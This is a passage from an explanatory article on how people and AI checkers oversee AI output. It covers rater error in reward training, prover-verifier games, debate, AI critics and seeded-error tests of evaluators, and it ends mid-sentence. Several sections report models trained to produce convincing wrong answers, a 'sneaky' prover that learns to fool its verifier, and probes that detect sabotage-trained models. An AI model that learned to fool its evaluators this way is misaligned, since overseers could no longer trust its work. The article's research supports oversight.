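So the experiment is decent evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't distinguish correct arguments from convincing ones, but poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. The programming result holds up better because the study openly used a weak test by design, though it comes from only ten students and one small model.

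Under a remedy proposed in *RLHS* (2025), raters judge an answer after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it, so a confident tone counts for less. Detecting the errors from a model's internal activity looks harder. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small program that reads this activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, such a failure shows only that the probe didn't transfer from one task to the other, and the model may still contain a usable signal.

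### Do rating errors cancel out?

The usual defence of imperfect ratings is that there are many of them, which is a good defence if the errors are random. Suppose careful raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time, but 30% of ratings come from tired or bored people who choose at random. The right answer still wins 78% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). The reward model needs more data, but it still learns to score the right answer higher.

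Collecting more ratings makes the majority answer less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of picking the right answer, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 2% of the time.

The programming experiment suggests that raters tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between evaluators' verdicts and the truth was 0.49. If two evaluators' mistakes had been unrelated, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, but the actual figure was 0.63. They agreed with each other more than with the truth, probably because they were all writing the same sort of simple test.

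Random errors can also do harm indirectly. Raters who know no astrophysics may guess which of two answers is correct. Their guesses cancel out, so the reward model learns nothing about the physics. If the same raters slightly prefer longer answers, that preference doesn't cancel out, and it is all the reward model learns from those comparisons.

### The conditions under which people rate

Wen and colleagues cite research in which overloaded evaluators rely on shortcuts and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Time pressure is therefore likely to make errors more common and to bias them toward approving such answers.

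The time limits in their experiment were similar to real ones. Sawyer, the rater for Google, had ten minutes per task. Raters of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Some of those tasks involved comparing an AI's sentences with their sources, and Google warned in its instructions that the sentences would often misrepresent or add to the sources. The instructions for other tasks didn't call for a rigorous fact check. In May 2023 a worker for Appen, another of Google's contractors, wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

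Time limits can also determine who gets paid. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes online work that included reviewing AI output, where software calculated performance from the time each task took and gave the task to somebody else if the worker ran over. Salomons, who had come from a government job where accuracy came first, calls the limits a "reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy. This is one person's account of one employer, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, also covers time pressure, along with unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

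Training for the job can be very short. According to the Guardian investigation that Casilli reproduces, Jackson-Artis had less than a week of it before rating and editing answers for GlobalLogic. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes Katya, a former journalist who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. One Sunday evening she was offered work judging chatbot conversations for tone and for how well they followed instructions. The introductory video call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

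Rating guidelines can be long, and they change. Google's public guidelines for search raters, who do a related job, ran to about 180 pages in 2025. That April, GlobalLogic's raters received new safety guidelines that allowed a model to repeat a user's slur but not to produce one of its own. A rater who missed the update would have marked such answers wrongly every time, and collecting more ratings from the same person would not have fixed the error.

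Gemini's raters were told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" (quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*), but Google later withdrew that option.

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied, in a statement published by Android Authority, that raters not only judge content but also give useful feedback on style and format. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

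If Google uses the ratings only to measure its systems, as it says, its raters' mistakes don't enter a reward model. They can still influence which model people get, because a team that releases the higher-rated of two versions is selecting for whatever raters prefer, including persuasive mistakes. Choosing once between two versions has a much weaker effect than training against a reward many thousands of times, but in the same direction. McNamara's point about style is partly right, since a rater can see that an answer is badly laid out without knowing any astrophysics. But that judgment is useful only if the company keeps it separate from the rater's view of the physics.

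### Replacing raters with automatic checks

Much training now uses automated checks instead of human raters. A program can run a model's code against tests, or compare its final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and it applies the same standard to every answer. 凤凰网 describes software engineering as the exception to an industry-wide worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding smart without becoming reliable. There is no objective test of quality for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for such work.

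Where a thorough test exists, automatic checking largely resolves the worry about raters' mistakes. But automatic checks can miss errors too. The programming reward in the 2024 experiment was automatic, and it failed because it used only two easy tests when the problems came with 34 on average. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

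Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder for people to check, even if every answer is graded correctly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on a less trained model's.

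This matters wherever a person still has to read the output. Nobody needs to follow the reasoning if a program has already confirmed the answer, but most questions users ask have no recorded answer.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tried to fix this with a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, a much weaker model that in the main experiments used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training, judges whether they are correct. The game runs in rounds:

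1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover gets one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

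The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties, which real models only approximate. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those a prover generates to fool it.

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

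Over successive rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, though nobody had trained the models on human judgments of clarity. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. Training became unstable if the verifier was far too small, and if the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

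#### What checkability costs

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

With those figures, the readable model gets 40% of problems wrong and the other model gets 20% wrong. The readable model therefore lets fewer wrong answers past an evaluator only if the evaluator misses its wrong answers less than half as often. People made nearly twice as many errors on the unreadable solutions, so they would miss about the same number of wrong answers from each model. This comparison is rough because the errors also include good solutions that people rejected. If it holds, the more accurate model would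 be the better choice on these problems, since it also gives more right answers. Readability is worth more when it lowers accuracy less or helps evaluators catch more wrong answers.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the trade-off by using two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game.

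The loss of accuracy disappears in this experiment, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured. They also note that their version of the ordinary game gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the model's low score in that game. A translation gives reasons for the answer but doesn't record how the solver reached it. That's enough for checking a sum, but not for learning why an agent chose an action.

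All of this depends on problems with known answers, at least during training, and the human tests covered only school maths. It is still unknown whether a model trained this way would also write legal memos that are easier to check.

Another approach leaves the written solution unchanged and lets the checker ask questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) builds on earlier work in which a false claim has a chance *q* of surviving each round of questions, so its chance of surviving *T* rounds is at most *q*<sup>*T*</sup>. If *q* is one half, at most about 3% of false claims survive five rounds. But the checker has to find the error before reaching a "fatigue limit", and Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantees assumed an ideal checker and independent rounds. Someone who misunderstands a concept in the first round will probably still misunderstand it in the fifth. *Trust but Verify*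 used a language model as the checker, and its strong results on a set of hard science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the model had enough knowledge to keep challenging the answers.

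## Redesigning a check that people cannot carry out

Most organizations that check AI output can't retrain the model to write answers that are easier to check, but they can change the check. They can look at fewer outputs, ask evaluators a smaller question about each one, share the work with an AI checker, or decide not to use the output. An institution that accepts outside submissions can also cap their number, as Naito proposes. Each option lets some errors through or requires giving something up, so the choice depends on which errors the organization can tolerate.

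### Checking fewer outputs

The company whose AI writes 200 reports a day would need seven evaluators to check them all. One evaluator can check about 29 a day. If the company picks those 29 at random, it will miss most of the bad reports, but it still has a good chance of learning that the AI has a recurring fault.

If a fraction *f* of the reports contain the fault, a random report is free of it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* random reports are all free of it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one faulty report is therefore

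1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the AI invents a reference in 5% of its reports, one day's 29 checks have a 77% chance of turning up an example, and three days' checks have a 99% chance. Rarer faults take much longer to find:

| Share of reports with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks needed if the evaluator notices only 60% of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
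| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The last column uses 0.6 × *f* in place of *f*, because a faulty report in the sample helps only if the evaluator recognizes the fault. Likewise, if an evaluator checks 299 reports for a fault and doesn't find it, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of reports, but only if the evaluator would have noticed it.

Sampling works well for systematic faults, because once somebody finds an invented reference, the company can look for the cause, and fixing it also improves the reports that nobody reads. A single catastrophic mistake, such as an agent deleting the customer database, is likely to be missed, because a random check of 10% of the agent's actions has only a 10% chance of including the deletion. Irreversible actions therefore need a check every time, even if an automatic classifier does most of these checks.

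Sampling also works poorly when every case matters to somebody. The Los Angeles court could review a random tenth of its debt cases thoroughly and learn that about 4% of its default judgments have a major defect. But of the 1,200 people a year who face a judgment with such a defect, about 1,080 would get no benefit unless the court changed how it handled the rest of the cases.

A company that knows where errors are likely can find more of them by checking those reports than by checking a purely random sample. Suppose 40 of the 200 reports are on medical topics, and 10% of those contain a serious error, compared with 1% of the other 160. On average, 29 reports chosen at random would contain 0.8 serious errors, while 29 medical reports would contain 2.9. Evaluators would probably also miss a smaller share of the errors in the medical reports, since people are better at spotting errors that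 turn up often.

The 1% estimate could be wrong without anyone finding out, so the company should keep some checks random. Checking five randomly chosen non-medical reports a day would cover 100 in a month of 20 working days. Those 100 should contain about one serious error if the estimate is right, and about five if the true rate is 5%.

### Judging one alleged error

An evaluator may be unable to check a 50-page proof but still able to tell whether one step follows from the step before it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to compare AI models on problems that people can't reliably write, solve or grade themselves.

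A *witness* is evidence of a specific error. It must prove that the answer is wrong, and a checker must be able to verify it by reading only a small excerpt of the answer. A counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction between two lines can be a witness. A *bounded verifier* is a person or program with a fixed budget of time or effort. It examines the witness and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The verifier may run out of budget, but it must never uphold a false claim of error.

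In the experiment, eight AI models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer one another's questions, which produced 2,464 question-answer pairs. The model that wrote a question could accept an answer or claim that it contained a specific error. If it claimed an error, the two models argued for up to five turns each, and the other models voted on the claim. Disputed cases went to people with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science.

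People had to settle only 44 accusations against answers, under 2% of the pairs. The resulting ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their scores in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). But the labelling still took about 90 hours. People judged 186 claims in all, including some from preliminary experiments, and if the 90 hours cover all of them, each of these small questions took an expert about half an hour.

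Another major reason so few cases reached people was that the AI judges usually agreed with the AI critics. The panels upheld 566 accusations and rejected 10 without sending any of them to a person. Marro and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, but people had decided so few cases that almost any replacement would have left the ranking much the same.

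The guarantee is also one-sided. A witness that a sound verifier upholds proves the answer wrong, but an answer can still be wrong if no critic produces a witness. In the experiment, another AI model examined 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had proved wrong, and judged that the answers in 160 pairs contradicted each other. If that is right, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Such contradictions were very rare between the strongest models, but two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

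This approach fits mathematics, code and factual claims with a source. It is a poor fit when people disagree about what counts as an error, or when no specific part of the output is wrong, as in a policy paper that ignores the best alternative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) points out that two reviews of a scientific paper can give similar overall scores while raising entirely different criticisms. The study's 45 expert scientists therefore judged each criticism separately, on whether it was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence supported it. An evaluator could ask the same three questions about each error that an AI critic alleges in a report.

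#### Criticism of criticism

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a criticism is easier than making one. (This is a different team from the one that studied hurried evaluators.) Of the 32 graduates who took part, some answered multiple-choice questions. A second group critiqued the answers by reading two of them, with their working, and then giving their own. A third group judged two of these critiques, and a last group judged the third group's judgments.

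On school mathematics, accuracy rose in stages from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%, and each stage took a person about 15 minutes per question. Some of the gain came from using more people, since a majority vote among people who answered separately reached 86% with the same total effort.

The benefit ended sooner when an AI wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics, people scored 44% alone, and the larger of the two AI models scored 63%. People scored 69% when they judged that model's answers, 70% when they judged its critiques, and 66% when they judged its critiques of those critiques. The extra level didn't help, though the final drop was three questions out of 64 and could be due to chance.

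### Letting experts rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge an answer because it crosses several fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgments like this one.

The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different expert's field. For each question, the organizer picks one expert at random and asks whether the answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the option from that field is taken as the answer, and otherwise it is ruled out.

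An AI that chose the correct option can't have chosen the one the expert ruled out. An AI that chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options hits the ruled-out one with probability 1 / (*K* − 1), because the organizer picked the expert at random. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

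These judgments carry less information than full answers, so the organizer needs more of them. To match the precision of one full answer takes

1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*

judgments, or about four in this example. The cost rises steeply when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, one full answer is worth 71 judgments. Experts' mistakes also count for more, since an error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimate by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

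Yin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of medical research, sorted by type of disease. The estimate from ruled-out options was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. The researchers generated the experts' judgments from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the test shows that the formula works but not how reliably cardiologists rule out heart disease.

Partitioned supervision suits an organization that wants to know how good an AI is overall, but it helps much less when someone has to approve a single diagnosis. If the AI diagnosed heart disease, a cardiologist can reject that answer. If it diagnosed a lung disease, the cardiologist's "not the heart" gives the person approving the diagnosis almost no evidence about whether it is right.

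### Sharing the work with an AI checker

An AI checker can take over the cases it handles well and leave the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Online workers and an AI with a search engine rated whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their ratings with labels from high-quality human raters.

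The AI rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched it. When that share was 62% or lower, the researchers used the workers' majority verdict instead.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with the low-confidence sentences sent to people | 89.3% |
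| The same, with people also shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Workers handled only 280 of the sentences, about 15%. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3%. Adding weaker raters made the whole system more accurate because they handled only the sentences on which they were better than the AI.

#### What to show the evaluator

Jain and colleagues also compared nine ways of displaying the AI's work. Only the display limited to search results and selected quotations significantly improved people's accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's rating was correct, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI's rating was wrong, the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

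Adding the AI's verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning made raters rely on the AI too much, and they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong. When shown both the verdict and the reasoning, they did very well on the sentences the AI had got right, but not well enough to make up for the extra mistakes.

The assistant's help also stopped working as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Routing still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. An organization that adopts an assistant because it helped new evaluators should test it again a few months later.

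There are other reasons for caution about the 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on. People from earlier rounds could also take part in the evidence round, so practice may have contributed to that round's success.

Routing also does not catch errors the AI makes confidently. The published figures imply that about 165 sentences still had the wrong rating in the best arrangement, and that no person saw about three quarters of them. A company could use part of the time it saves to check a random sample of the sentences that no person sees.

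#### Why adding a person often makes things worse

Usually, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, nearly all of which worked this way. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, a small effect), but better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64).

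The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two experiments with the same design illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

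Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. Routing avoids this problem because the evaluator no longer decides whom to trust. But only three experiments in the meta-analysis split the task between people and AI in advance, and the small gain they showed could have been due to chance. Google DeepMind's result is therefore better evidence for routing than the meta-analysis.

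Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better teamwork when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and worse teamwork when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so some other difference between them may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds, explanations may worsen the performance of most evaluators, who seldom find out whether an output they approved was wrong.

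All the experiments in the meta-analysis appeared before July 2023. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case is now more common.

### AI critics and debates with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, so a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can recognize it in the argument. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

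In the most recent human trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Roughly half started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

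That is a real improvement, but people who had read a debate still got more than four in ten claims wrong, and guessing between two answers would get half wrong. Combining several people's votes worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Small-group discussion after the debate did not help, which is a good reason to collect evaluators' verdicts before they talk to one another.

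Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves without having experts verify them, and the claims were simpler than the long pieces of work that people most need help overseeing.

In an earlier trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 judges with either mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Many judges still changed their answers after hearing the single adviser, in both directions. When the adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one, about half of them abandoned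 it. When the adviser was right and the judge had started out wrong, three quarters of judges corrected themselves.

A stronger adviser can make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate, because the advisers still argued for the wrong answer half the time.

But an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that consultancy can look artificially bad when the AI has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse, and that experiments tend to find smaller gains over consultancy when the judge can see the same evidence as the debaters. So these trials don't show that a debate beats asking one good AI for its honest answer. In Google DeepMind's study, raters who saw a short debate did no better than unaided raters, although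 the AI had no training in arguing both sides and the raters had a lot to read.

Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues report that a session on a single claim takes about 11 minutes. At that rate, a report with 30 disputed claims would take about five and a half hours, so debate suits a few important disagreements better than routine review.

Evaluators have less to do when they use an AI critic, because the critic only lists possible errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI's comments redirected the developers' attention. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

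Older results were more encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticize code. These critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review it, but the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

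Together, these trials suggest giving evaluators a critic's list when they can quickly confirm or dismiss each item, and telling them to look for serious errors before they read the list.

### Checking the checker

Relying on an AI checker may seem only to move the problem. People who can't judge the AI's work may also be unable to judge the checker's work, and a second AI used to check the checker would need checking too.

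People can measure how often the checker is wrong instead of following its reasoning in every case, so this objection is not decisive. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 code changes written by AI agents. All of the changes had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes, even at the highest effort setting tried. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI code review tool, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad.

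Anyone who needs a 90% detection rate can now tell that such a reviewer isn't enough on its own, even if they don't understand how it reads code.

The measurement still needs an answer key that somebody has checked. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and revised 11. They also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong code changes, the task may not have required the behavior that the failed test checked for. Without those 32, they could no longer show that more effort made the reviewers more accurate. Checking the answer key is still much less work than checking everything an agent writes, because people can spend days on 90 code changes once but not on every change. They have to repeat the exercise when the checker or the work it checks changes.

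Mathematical guarantees depend on measurements too. Zhang and colleagues state theirs in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The proof doesn't supply either rate, so anyone who relies on it has to measure both.

#### Errors that checkers share

A second check, like a second human checker, adds little unless its mistakes are fairly independent of the first one's. If every checker misses the same 20% of errors, those errors get through however many checkers the organization adds.

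Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short programs. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Detection of bugs that required knowledge of the program's purpose ranged from 0% to 100%, even with a panel of four models from three families. In all five reviews of one program, the AI reviewer criticized how the data was sorted, missed the actual bug and declared the code correct.

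People and AI probably overlap less in the problems they catch. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, but they fit Google DeepMind's finding that people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

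People lose this independence if they all start from the same AI review. In a very small test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a scientific paper from one shared AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely just because they had read the same list of problems, but their agreement could be mistaken for reliability. When the researchers had the AI examine its own critique, it gave itself an 8 and found no faults.

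A checker can also report accurately on what it examined and still mislead people because it examined too little. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which trying out the software worked well for problems the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator had to rely on evidence that software produced. A message that a backup succeeded may show only that a program ran, so someone has to restore a file to find out whether the backup works.

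### Leaving the output unused

If none of these changes makes the check good enough, the organization can reject all or part of the output. For example, an evaluator who had time to trace only ten of a report's thirty references can keep the claims those ten support and cut the rest.

Answers that nobody can check in the time available need a separate rule. Marro and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it leaves out so much that a verifier can't check it within budget, so the AI has to show its work. When people can't settle a dispute about an answer, they drop the case from their results. That works for a benchmark, but a hospital or court still has to decide what to do with the output, and the safe default is not to use it.

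Whether the check is good enough depends on what errors cost. Suppose a correct AI output saves a company $50, an undetected error costs it $5,000, and 2% of outputs contain an error. Correct outputs save an average of $49 per output (98% of $50). Errors cost an average of $100 per output with no check, $60 if evaluators catch 40% of them, and $40 if they catch 60%. Before paying the evaluators, the company loses $11 per output with the weaker check and gains $9 with the better one. If the better check costs more than $9 per output, the company would do better not to use the AI for this work, even though the check catches most of the errors.

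The calculation changes if the people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. If they would make the same $5,000 error 3% of the time, refusing the AI's output would raise the error rate from 2% to 3%.

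## Testing whether a checking procedure works in use

A company has to test its evaluators to know whether they catch 40% of errors or 60%, and such tests are rare even at the companies that build AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that outside researchers have tested the automatic monitors that watch AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

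The cheapest test should come first, because there is little point in measuring what a procedure catches if evaluators can't get through it.

### A timed trial with ordinary evaluators

In a timed trial, the people who will do the checking follow the written procedure under the normal deadline while someone records which steps they complete. They should check a normal-sized batch of outputs drawn at random from real work, because a designer who picks the examples may pick easy ones. The group should include new staff and people near the end of a shift.

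The record of which steps evaluators complete has to come from something other than their own ticks. The filmed surgical teams' paperwork showed nearly twice as many completed items as the video did. For a check on a computer, software can log which sources an evaluator opened, and an observer can sit beside a few people to see what the log misses. A step that most evaluators skip probably takes too long, is too hard or seems pointless to them. Evaluators who each skip different steps are more likely to be running out of time.

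A check can fit the schedule on average and still take too long for some reports. Suppose it takes 12 minutes on average and the schedule allows 15, but a quarter of the reports need more than 15. Evaluators will cut corners on that quarter, which probably contains the longest and most difficult reports.

Small trials also prove less than they seem to. If one evaluator in seven can't finish a check on time, a trial in which 20 evaluators check one report each would still show no failures about 5% of the time. Twenty reports checked by one person would be weaker evidence still, since that person may just be a fast reader.

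### Planting errors

To find out what evaluators catch, an organization can plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real items and count how many the evaluators find. Some regulators already require this. As Pistillo and colleagues note, US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose correct results they don't know alongside real patients' samples.

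Suppose the company with 200 reports a day plants 40 errors and its evaluators catch 30. The detection rate is 75%, but 40 is a small sample. If *n* is the number of seeds and *p* the share caught, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With 30 of 40 planted errors caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 60% to 86%. With 120 of 160 caught, it narrows to between 68% and 81%.

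With the error rate of 2% and the limit of 0.2% used earlier, evaluators have to catch 90% of the errors. The whole interval lies below that, so this check fails. To pass with 40 seeded errors, evaluators would have to catch all 40, because catching 39 would leave the lower end of the interval below 90%.

The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many errors evaluators missed. Suppose they found 120 real errors among 8,000 reports in the same period. If they also catch 75% of real errors, the reports contained about 160, and evaluators missed about 40. That is 0.5% of the reports, or two and a half times the limit.

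The organization should decide in advance what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). The check therefore looks much more useful if a catch means doubting the AI's rating than if it means changing a decision.

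#### Why seeding can flatter the evaluators

Seeding makes errors more common, and people are better at finding common errors. If 2% of the 200 daily reports contain a serious error, evaluators meet four a day. Planting all 40 seeds in one day would raise that to 44, or 22% of the reports, and the evaluators would have a much easier job than usual. Planting one a day takes two months but raises the rate only to 2.5%. (Somebody has to keep a list of the seeds and remove the missed ones before a customer reads them.)

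Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used slow seeding in breast-cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate test. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the test.

An organization can copy both halves of this design. If evaluators catch 85% of seeds in a test session and 70% of similar ones in daily work, the session overstates their daily catch rate by 15 percentage points, and managers can adjust later session results down accordingly. This adjustment also corrects for some of the effect of knowing about the test, which Pistillo and colleagues expect to make reviewers look better than they are.

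Seeds can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a T among Ls, and extra trials with known targets helped them find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. With two kinds of target, the benefit to each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Permanent seeding may therefore be worthwhile for the improvement in detection alone. But a detection rate measured this way holds only while the seeding continues, and mainly for errors that resemble the seeds.

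Evaluators who expect seeds may also just become more suspicious. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that inserting known cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, without convincing evidence that they had become better at recognizing one. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d*′:

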